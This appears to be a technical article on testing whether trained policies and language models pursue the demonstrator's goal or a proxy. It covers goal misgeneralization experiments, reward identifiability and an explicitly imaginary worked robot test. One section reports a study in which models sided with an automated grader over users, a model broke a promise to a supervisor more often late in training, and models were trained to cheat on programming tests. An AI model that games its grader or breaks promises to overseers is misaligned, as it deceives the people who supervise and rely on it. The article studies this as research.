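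The network plans from both ends. It marks a first move next to each box and a last move next to each target, then extends both paths square by square until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it. If two complete paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The main parts of this mechanism also appeared in four more agents that were trained separately.

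So the target squares directly shape the plan, and eight other channels mainly mark where the targets are. Editing those channels so that the agent planned backward from an empty square would test whether it represents a goal more directly than editing its planned moves would. If the agent then pushed a box to the empty square by a suitable route, this would resemble the mouse going to places without cheese.

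Taufeeque and colleagues scored their edits to planned moves by how often the agent took a different move that the researchers had chosen. For box movements, writing into the channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and using a probe in 82.5%, a small difference given the uncertainty of about two points in each figure. For the agent's own movements, writing into the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and using a probe in only 20.7%. The researchers explain that the probes also put weight on channels that vary with the plan without influencing the move. A probe that reads a variable well may therefore be a poor tool for changing it, and an edit can fail because of the probe.

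In training, each step slightly reduced the agent's reward, and the agent normally takes short paths. In one experiment, the researchers planted two unfinished paths in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer path. When the longer path ended three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter path. It apparently prefers whichever path connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one. The experiment used a single hand-made level and an artificial starting state, but it shows how an edit can separate two preferences that normally lead to the same behaviour.

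Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that reasons internally to pursue a goal. They have good evidence for the reasoning, since they can trace how the network extends, rejects and selects paths. Their evidence about the goal is weaker. They compare the path activations to estimates of value, but these activations don't include the penalty for each step, and the researchers can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

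The same work gives a clear example of failure through lack of skill. The agent had trained on grids of 10 by 10 squares. In much larger grids, it started a plan towards the right target, but the plan faded before its two ends met. The agent failed on winding levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, but could solve them up to 25 by 25 after some of the network's connection weights were multiplied by 1.2.

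### How much depends on the grid and the researcher

A researcher who wants to redirect the mouse knows where to edit the activations, because the channels are laid out like the maze. Few larger policies are as easy to edit. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, could never change their language model's move by patching a single layer. But the image tokens of a VLA start out as patches of the camera image, so a tester could try marking a new location in them, at a layer before they take in information from the instruction.

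Human judgement also played a large part. Mini and colleagues chose their channels by eye and adjusted the strength of their edits to get the best results. Bush and colleagues decided in advance what to probe for and built levels that suited the edits. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gives some idea of how much such choices matter. Du and Chung gave groups of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the research question, without the original paper or web access. The groups recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings, and did better at probing than at changing the plans. Other AI research systems recovered at most 19.2% of the findings, and unsuitable early choices of what to probe for held them back. The models may have seen the original paper in training, but the weaker systems used the same models, so they would have had the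 same advantage.

### Signs of the same thing in larger networks

Researchers have found look-ahead in Leela, a strong chess network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that patching the squares of future moves, up to the seventh, affects Leela's choice of move, although the effect varies greatly between kinds of puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that preferences learned in training can override this look-ahead. A plan that influences behaviour in most positions may therefore be overridden in others, much as the maze agent sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

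Language models are a closer parallel to policies trained on demonstrations, since much of their training is predicting text that people wrote. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a condition for planning that resembles redirection. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word and must also shape the preceding words to fit it. For example, a model that plans to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" should first write "an". In models from the Qwen-3 family, switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even in medium-sized models that usually got the article wrong.

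Longer plans were harder to find. The Qwen-3 models often chose a rhyme in advance when completing a couplet, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) changed the planned rhyme and the model wrote a different line to suit the new word, the textual equivalent of a new route through the maze. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar two-part definition and reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models, so researchers don't yet agree on how common it is.

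As with robot policies, the best place to make the edit differs between models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), patching the line break in a couplet redirected Gemma-3-27B to another rhyme in up to 63% of cases. The same patch had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line, but patching that word did redirect them.

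## Checking that the goal is the demonstrator's

A policy can fully meet the standard for a goal representation and still pursue the wrong outcome. The maze mouse took sensible routes to the top-right corner, although it was rewarded in training only for reaching cheese. Probes and patches can reveal such a goal, but the tester still has to compare it with what the demonstrator wanted. This requires testing the policy in scenes where the demonstrator's goal leads to different actions than a proxy, which is a goal that only coincided with the demonstrator's in training.

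### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the problem experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021). Their agents learned from rewards rather than from a demonstrator, so the designers' goal takes the place of the demonstrator's.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

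An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers used an invisible coin to measure how often this happens. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have influenced it slightly. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. The original levels varied enormously, but not in the coin's placement, which was the one feature that separated the two goals.

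Instead of the proxy "run to the right", the agent might have learned to seek the end wall, so the researchers made that wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which rules out the wall as its destination.

The network had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, and adding a coin did not discernibly change them. A tester who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that it was to reach the wall. Two parts of one network can therefore reflect different proxies, and the tester has to check which proxy matches the behaviour.

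A proxy can also be a step towards the intended goal. In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A cup policy could similarly learn holding the cup as its goal if every demonstration that ended well included a long, secure grip.

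### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

Langosco and colleagues also wanted a formal way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that had merely become incompetent. They adapted a calculation by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which compares two explanations of an observed path τ. Either an "agent" was heading for some goal R, or a "device" d was following fixed reactions:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) w(R), summed over goals,

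p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) w(d), summed over devices,

where w is the weight each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

The test used a 20-by-20 grid in which every reachable square was a possible goal. A device could detect only what was in the square ahead of it, such as a wall, and always tended to react to it in the same way. In the table, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

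| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets a memorised route, then along that route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The calculation classified the robust and misgeneralizing paths as goal-directed, but not the incompetent one. To identify which goal a path served, the researchers would then compare p(τ | R) w(R) across the goals.

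The researchers scripted these paths themselves, so the table shows that the definition works as intended, not that it can diagnose a trained network. The verdict also depends on the list of devices. A device that had memorised the best move for every square would produce the same paths as an agent, and the calculation avoids this problem only because its devices can detect so little. The list of goals matters just as much, because a tester who considers only "cup on the tray" and "cup in the sink" can't discover a policy whose goal is an empty patch of table. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights over goals and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

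### Colour, shape and luck

A proxy may be something no person would think of. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. It seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They first noticed that shrinking the image shown to the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. After redrawing the objects to remove this difference, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set each network's initial weights and its training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem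 to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation is that the network receives the picture as separate grids of red, green and blue values. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either grid. An agent that uses the green grid can still detect a green line, which an observer could mistake for a preference for shape. One that uses the red grid goes for the gem, which an observer could mistake for a preference for colour. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

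Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. A tester therefore can't assume that a retrained policy has the same goal as its predecessor, even if the data and training program haven't changed. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, so there is also no general rule about which feature matters more.

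### Many goals fit the same demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, from observed behaviour. Work on this problem shows how much even a perfect learner could infer from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and found a great many. Some are trivial, such as the one that assigns zero to every outcome and so makes all behaviour equally good. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), note that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

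Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. Suppose r is the reward for moving from state s to state s′, and φ assigns any number at all to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the optimal policy stays the same if the reward becomes

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay.

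Suppose a world has two states, with the cup either on the table or on the tray. The original reward r is 1 for every step that ends with the cup on the tray. Let γ = 0.9, φ(table) = 0 and φ(tray) = 10.

| Step | r | γφ(s′) − φ(s) | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table to tray | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Tray to tray | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tray to table | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The first reward, r, describes someone who wants the cup to be on the tray. The second, r′, describes someone who enjoys putting it there, doesn't care about it once it has arrived and hates taking it off. The same behaviour is best under both. Moving the cup to the tray and leaving it there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, under r, and also earns 10 under r′, all on the first step. Shuttling the cup back and forth earns about 5.3 under either. In general, the φ terms cancel from one step to the next until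 only −φ(starting state) remains. The total for every course of action from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking can't change.

Unlimited data would not remove this freedom. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for demonstrators who act somewhat randomly but favour better actions. If π(a | s) is the exact probability of each action, the rewards that explain it are

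r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and ν is any function of the state. (In the full version, π, r and ν can also change over time.) So one number per state remains free, as in the shaping formula with φ = −ν.

This ambiguity is mostly harmless to a tester, because the competing rewards lead to the same choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who wants a reward only to compute an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The dangerous ambiguity is between goals that produce the same behavior in the demonstrations but different behavior elsewhere, such as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and further experiments can reduce it.

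The most useful observations show what the demonstrator does when the candidate goals conflict. If the operator takes the cup to a tray in a new place and leaves a phone on the old patch of table, "keep this patch empty" no longer explains the operator's behavior. Small changes may not be enough to shift what the policy learns, though. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region at the top right of the maze, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

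Poor demonstrations can also help, but they don't identify the goal by themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines data from several suboptimal demonstrators, and many rewards still fit. To choose among them, its method penalises rewards that make actions nobody took look optimal, and selects one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes adding assumptions like these to choose a reward as a common response to the problem. If an assumption is wrong, the chosen reward may also be wrong.

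A tester also has to think of possible conflicting goals, and a language model can help list them. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of the maze task and examples of the mouse's runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the runs did not distinguish the cheese from its location as the goal. They then used GPT-4's judgements of runs in more varied mazes to train a new reward, and finished the mouse's training with that reward in the original mazes. This improved performance for most sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, but not when the cheese was always in the corner, because both goals still led to the same square.

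Training programs can also search for revealing scenes automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares randomly varying the training environments with selecting them by regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the best it could have earned. The regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization in grid worlds, though they didn't always find the theoretically recommended policy.

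### What infants take from a demonstration

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants, who can't explain what they think an adult was trying to do. Woodward (1998) repeatedly showed nine-month-olds an actor reaching for one of two toys until the infants lost interest, then swapped the toys' positions. The actor now reached either along the old path to the new toy or along a new path to the old toy. The infants looked longer when the toy changed than when the path changed, which suggests that they had seen the original reach as directed at a particular toy. They didn't show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of the arm touched the toy instead.

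The usual test swaps two objects and measures what the policy does. A test based on Woodward's design would instead measure how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions. After training the policy on reaches for a cup, the tester swaps the cup and a bowl and records two new demonstrations, one to each object. For each, the tester computes the average of −log π(a | h, g), the quantity that behavioural cloning minimises. A higher value means that the policy assigns the recorded actions a lower probability. If the policy has learned that the cup is the goal, the value should be higher for the reach to the bowl, even though that reach follows the old path. The tester also needs a second policy trained on reaches for the bowl, in case reaches for one object are easier to predict. Policies that generate movements from noise don't give these probabilities directly, so the tester would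 have to estimate them.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) asked whether infants copy a movement more often when the adult seems to have chosen it. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free on the table, 69% of the infants later used their own heads. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, only 21% did. The researchers concluded that infants copy an odd method if nothing forced the adult to use it, and otherwise achieve the same goal in the easier way.

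Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation based on movement. An infant who leans forward needs its hands for support, so it can more easily match an adult whose hands are on the table than one whose hands are under a blanket. The researchers tested 95 infants in five conditions that varied how easily infants could match the movement and how sensible it looked. Ease of matching explained the results better.

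For a robot, the operator could demonstrate closing a drawer with the side of the arm, with the gripper carrying a bowl in one set of demonstrations and empty in the other. A separate copy of the policy learns from each set and is then tested on the drawer with an empty gripper. A policy that separates the goal from the circumstances should use the gripper after the first set and may copy the arm movement after the second. But the objection of Paulus and colleagues also applies here. The test scene looks more like the second set, so a policy that retrieves whatever movement went with the most similar image would show the same difference. The tester should therefore add demonstrations in which the gripper is carrying something but could still have closed the drawer. These look like the first set, but the operator did not need to use the arm.

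### Training on failed attempts

In most demonstrations, the demonstrator succeeds, so a learner can achieve the same goal just by copying the movements. Copying a failed attempt would only reproduce the failure. Meltzoff (1995) showed eighteen-month-olds an adult trying to do things such as pull apart a toy dumb-bell. The adult's hands slipped off each time, but the children pulled the dumb-bell apart about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made similar movements, and the children who watched it mostly did not pull the dumb-bell apart.

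The most direct test of whether a policy has taken up the demonstrator's goal is to train it only on failed attempts, because it would then have to depart from the recorded movements to succeed. Suppose an operator repeatedly tries to put a cup on a tray. Each time, the cup catches on the rim and ends up on the table to the left, and the operator pushes it towards the tray again before the recording stops. No recording shows the cup on the tray. At test, a policy that copies movements should leave the cup to the left, while one that has inferred the goal should get it over the rim.

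Several details determine whether the result means anything:

- **The misses have to fall on one side.** If they are scattered around the tray, a policy that averages them will put the cup in the middle and succeed by accident.
- **The instruction must not name the goal.** A label such as "task seven" prevents the policy from getting the answer from the word "tray".
- **The policy needs the skill already.** It should have practised lifting objects over rims in other tasks, or a failure could be due to incompetence.
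- **A comparison policy should learn from deliberate placements.** The operator calmly puts the cup down to the left of the tray and makes no second attempt. This policy should leave the cup there too.

Another comparison policy should receive no demonstrations of the new task. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) argued that the children in Meltzoff's study may have done the obvious thing with the objects once the adult had drawn their attention to the right parts. A robot can likewise put things on a tray without inferring the demonstrator's goal, particularly if its earlier training included many trays.

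Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the misses, so the policy would normally reproduce them. A failure on this test is therefore weak evidence about what the policy represented beforehand. A success would be striking, and would probably depend on varied earlier training, as the transfer of the egg-sorting rule from human video did. The tester also shouldn't tell the training program that the attempts failed. Grollman and Billard (2011) built a robot learner that avoided repeating people's failed movements, but they had told it that the demonstrations were failures, so it didn't have to infer that.

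### When the grader and the user want different things

Researchers can draw the same contrast in language models by changing what a model believes people want. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that serves the user and one that serves the grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training models on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described conflicting preferences.

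Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Teaching only the grader's preference didn't work either, because a model might infer that users want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader G prefers some feature f and another party D prefers its opposite. In the other, their preferences are reversed. The measure is

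gap = R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f),

where R is how often the model's output has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They first tested this on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, so the method can miss a preference that isn't firmly established.

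They then examined four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The preferences were about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed that tool to finish its work.

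| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task done did little to make it less honest. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, which became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested only that copy might have concluded that the model valued keeping promises.

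Training a model to cheat on its programming tests also widened the gap. In one comparison, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, and the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. However, a bias in the documents would not easily explain the difference between early and late stages, because the same documents were used for both.

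A similar conflict can arise for a robot policy if its developers keep only the recordings that an automatic checker accepts. Suppose the checker uses one camera and accepts any recording in which the cup appears to be on the tray. The operators want the cup on the tray, but the checker would also accept a cup held between the camera and the tray. The tester could place the tray where holding the cup in that position is much easier than putting it down on the tray, and see which the arm does.

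### Predicting the behaviour before running it

All these tests let a researcher explain the result afterwards, and a flexible explanation can fit almost any result. The strongest available check is to predict from the policy's internals what it will do under a specified shift, and then run the policy under that shift. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes predicting behaviour as harder than monitoring it, but more desirable.

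In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed that interpretation can predict how small networks behave on unseen data. They trained 270 networks to classify strings of brackets. In training, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())". Every unacceptable string had neither property. All the networks learned the task almost perfectly, but they differed in how they classified strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

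The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that gather information from different positions in a string. In some networks, certain heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But disabling these heads showed that some types had been suppressing the rule. An internal pattern can therefore predict a policy's behaviour without producing it, so an intervention is still needed to test whether the pattern causes the behaviour.

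A few networks classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, a rule they didn't use on familiar ones. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. A policy might likewise retain an old motor pattern that it suppresses only in the training scenes, and tests in those scenes would never reveal it.

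Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about causes in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In their language models, features with a causal role predicted correct answers under distribution shift better than other features did. However, Li and colleagues compared many networks to learn which rule each would follow, while Huang and colleagues predicted when a model's outputs would be right. A tester with a single robot policy can't compare it with 269 others, so features that have passed a patching test are the safer basis for a prediction.

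The prediction also has to be more accurate than predictions made without internal evidence. Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences from the sequence of training goals alone. A model they had fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages. A colleague who knows the training data and the behavioural results, but not the results from the probes and patches, should make a separate prediction for the cup policy. If both predictions are equally accurate, the internal evidence has not improved the prediction.

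If probes and patches in ordinary scenes suggest that the policy identifies the tray by its red colour, the tester chooses a shift that no earlier test included, such as a blue tray beside a red chopping board, with both in new places. Before the run, the tester predicts in writing that the arm will take the cup to the board. The tester also records that a policy with the demonstrator's goal would take it to the tray, and one with a stored path would take it to the tray's old place. The tester fixes the number of trials and how close to the board counts as an approach, and makes no further changes to the probes. If the arm takes the cup to the blue tray, the policy has done what the demonstrator wanted, but the tester's account of its goal was wrong.

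## A complete test worked through with numbers

The policy and all the results in this example, including those for the controls, are imaginary. A VLA has learned to use a robot arm to lift either a cup or a bowl from a table, whichever the instruction names. Its developers fine-tuned it on 200 demonstrations in which the objects always stood on the same two spots, 40 centimetres apart, with the cup on the left in half of them and on the right in the rest. With the objects on those spots, the policy succeeds in 49 of 50 runs. A tester wants to know whether it replays paths, steers toward fixed spots or steers toward the named object, and whether the answer also holds for a different arm.

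### Decisions before the first run

The tester plans 50 runs per condition, each in a different scene. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) also used 50 runs for each real-world task, policy and condition. The tester has to keep this number fixed, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false positive more likely. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows early stopping without this problem and needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests.

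The tester also writes down the scoring rules. The arm "goes to" an object if the gripper comes within 3 centimetres of it before first closing. A run is void only if equipment fails before the arm moves, in which case the tester repeats it in the same scene. Written rules matter because observers can judge the same run differently. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall three of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success. They recommend that whoever designed the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else do the scoring.

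The tester runs every policy in one scene, in random order, before setting up the next, and the person scoring doesn't know which policy is running. The TRI team did this too. This procedure protects the comparison against changes in the room, which can greatly affect performance. One policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested fell from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in eight after they reorganised their laboratory.

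Finally, an operator steers the second arm through the task by remote control and succeeds in 47 of 50 attempts. The arm can therefore do the task, although this doesn't show that the policy can control the arm.

### Two control policies with known answers

The tester trains two more policies with the same architecture. One is the fixed-path control. In its training data, the cup and bowl stand in scattered positions, but every recorded movement follows a path to one of the two usual spots. Following the object would increase this policy's training error, so it learns to ignore the object's exact position.

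The object-seeking control learns from 200 demonstrations with the objects spread evenly over an area of 60 by 40 centimetres. Varied positions generally help, but they don't guarantee that a policy seeks the object. In *MOVE* (2025), objects moved during the demonstrations, and average success in simulated tasks rose from 22.2% to 39.1%. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a policy on one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions. When they put the cup between those positions, the policy almost exactly replayed one of the recorded paths, and it also replayed a recorded path when they showed it a picture of a cat or a dog.

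That would be a serious problem here. With 200 positions in 2,400 square centimetres, neighbouring positions are about 3.5 centimetres apart, and on a square grid no cup could be more than 2.5 centimetres from one of them. A policy that replayed the nearest path would pass the 3-centimetre test every time. The tester therefore checks the control with a score that He and colleagues devised:

S = 1 − (distance from the run to the nearest training path) / (distance between the two nearest training paths).

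The measure is 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a path halfway between two recorded ones. For cups midway between training positions, the control averages 0.55, so it adjusts its path to the cup's position.

### Results of the robot runs

In the patching tests, the donor run supplies the activations. Its instruction names the bowl, while the patched run's instruction names the cup.

| Test and outcome counted | Policy under test | 95% interval | Fixed-path control | Object-seeking control |
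|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup moved 15 cm: arm goes to its new place | 41 of 50 | 69–90% | 3 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Route blocked: arm detours and reaches the cup | 33 of 50 | 52–78% | 1 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Untrained second arm: lifts the cup | 12 of 50 | 14–37% | 9 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Early-layer patch: arm goes to the bowl's present place | 37 of 50 | 60–84% | 2 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Random patch, same layer: arm goes to the bowl's present place | 2 of 50 | 1–13% | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
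| Late-layer patch: arm goes to the bowl's place in the donor run | 48 of 50 | 87–99% | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, for which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the formula. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For the moved cup, p = 41/50 = 0.82, so the limits are

(0.82 + 0.038 ± 0.113) / 1.077 = 0.69 and 0.90.

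If the tester repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the policy's true rate. Eight successes in ten runs would have given an interval of 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use. Even for 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a lower limit of 83.2%.

### The moved cup and the blocked route

The fixed-path control reached the moved cup in three runs, because its path happened to pass close by. The difference between the policies is 0.82 − 0.06 = 0.76. A common way to find its lower limit uses the lower Wilson limit of the higher rate and the upper limit of the other:

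0.76 − √[(0.82 − 0.69)² + (0.16 − 0.06)²] = 0.60.

The same calculation with the opposite ends gives an upper limit of 0.85. A difference of 60 to 85 percentage points is strong evidence against both a stored path and a fixed spot, since either would have sent the arm to the cup's old position.

In three of the nine misses, the gripper fumbled beside the cup. In the other six, it closed on the old spot, so the policy still occasionally sends the arm there. If the tester had dropped those six runs afterwards because the policy "hadn't noticed the cup", the result would have been 41 of 44, or 93%, and the evidence of this error would have been lost.

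When the route was blocked, the policy beat the fixed-path control by 64 points, with an interval of 48 to 76. This is further evidence against a stored path, but it doesn't rule out a fixed spot, because the cup was on one of its usual spots. In 14 of the 17 failures, the policy tried to go round the box but clipped it. The object-seeking control did little better, so most of these failures probably reflect the skill this training produces rather than the lack of a goal.

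Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw the value of recording failures when they compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the second in 14 of 20. When the first policy failed, it usually hadn't grasped the bar or had dropped it early. The second picked up the bar every time, and in all six of its failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

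### Why the second arm settles so little

The policy succeeded in 12 of 50 trials with the new arm, but the controls show that this result establishes neither partial transfer nor a lack of it. The tester had left the cup in its usual spots to see first whether the policy could manage the new arm at all. Because the policy outputs hand displacements, a replayed path could also lift the cup from those spots, and the fixed-path control did so in nine of 50 trials. The difference is 6 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to +22.

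The object-seeking control succeeded only 14 times. Two policies with opposite known answers therefore scored almost the same, so the test cannot show which one the tested policy resembles. Its result is not evidence for or against any hypothesis about the second arm.

### What the probe adds, and what counts as one observation

The tester also trains a probe on activations from before the arm moves to predict whether the named object is on the left or the right, and runs the usual comparisons with raw inputs and control labels. The probe makes two predictions for each of 50 test scenes, one per instruction. Chance accuracy is 50%. The probe is 98% accurate when the objects are in their usual spots, 90% at new locations, and 61% when it is trained on the first arm and tested on the second.

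The same kind of probe reaches 89% on the fixed-path control, so the 90% on the trained arm is little evidence for an object-directed goal. The control policy must also compute which side the named object is on to choose between its stored paths. The probe therefore shows that the network combines the instruction with the image, which is compatible with all three hypotheses about the trained arm.

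Whether 61% is significantly better than chance depends on what the tester counts as one observation. Treating all 100 predictions as independent gives an interval of 51% to 70%, which just excludes chance. But the two predictions from each scene share lighting, layout and camera view, so they may well be right or wrong together. If they always are, the tester has only 50 independent observations, and the interval widens to 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

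Counting time steps would be far worse. With 40 steps per run there would be 4,000 predictions, and an accuracy of 61% would seem certain to within 1.5 points. The effective number of observations is roughly

N / [1 + (m − 1)r],

where N is the number of predictions, m is the number from each scene and r is the correlation between predictions from the same scene. Here m = 80. Even with r = 0.5, the 4,000 predictions are worth only about 99 independent ones. In practice r is unknown, so it is simpler to draw 50 scenes at random from the 50, allowing repeats, recalculate the accuracy, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Mahato and Ren recommend resampling whole episodes for the same reason. Here the unit has to be the scene, since each scene contributes two episodes.

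The same problem occurs in published results. When Grant and colleagues blended activations from two tasks at equal strength, 34 of 35 runs followed the task that supplied them (the source task). If the runs were independent, the interval would be 85% to 99%. But as Grant and colleagues point out, the runs came from seven pairs of tasks, and the five runs in each pair shared a recording. In six of the seven pairs, all five runs followed the source task. Counting pairs instead of runs gives an interval of 49% to 97%.

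Repeating the same scenes doesn't solve this. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, report a score of 96.52% for π0.5 on LIBERO, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points across three complete runs. They present the standard deviation as a descriptive statistic, not a confidence interval. It measures how much the score changes when the same benchmark is rerun, and new scenes could change the score much more. Some of the variation comes from the policy's own noise. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the action expert's random starting noise still shifted average success by two or three points after many repetitions of identical scenes.

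Borderline results are also worth repeating with a second batch of runs. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) measured how combining disturbances affected π0.5 and found a difference of −7 points, with an interval from −13.5 to −0.5. An independent repetition gave a difference of −3 points. The larger effects appeared again on repetition.

### The two patches

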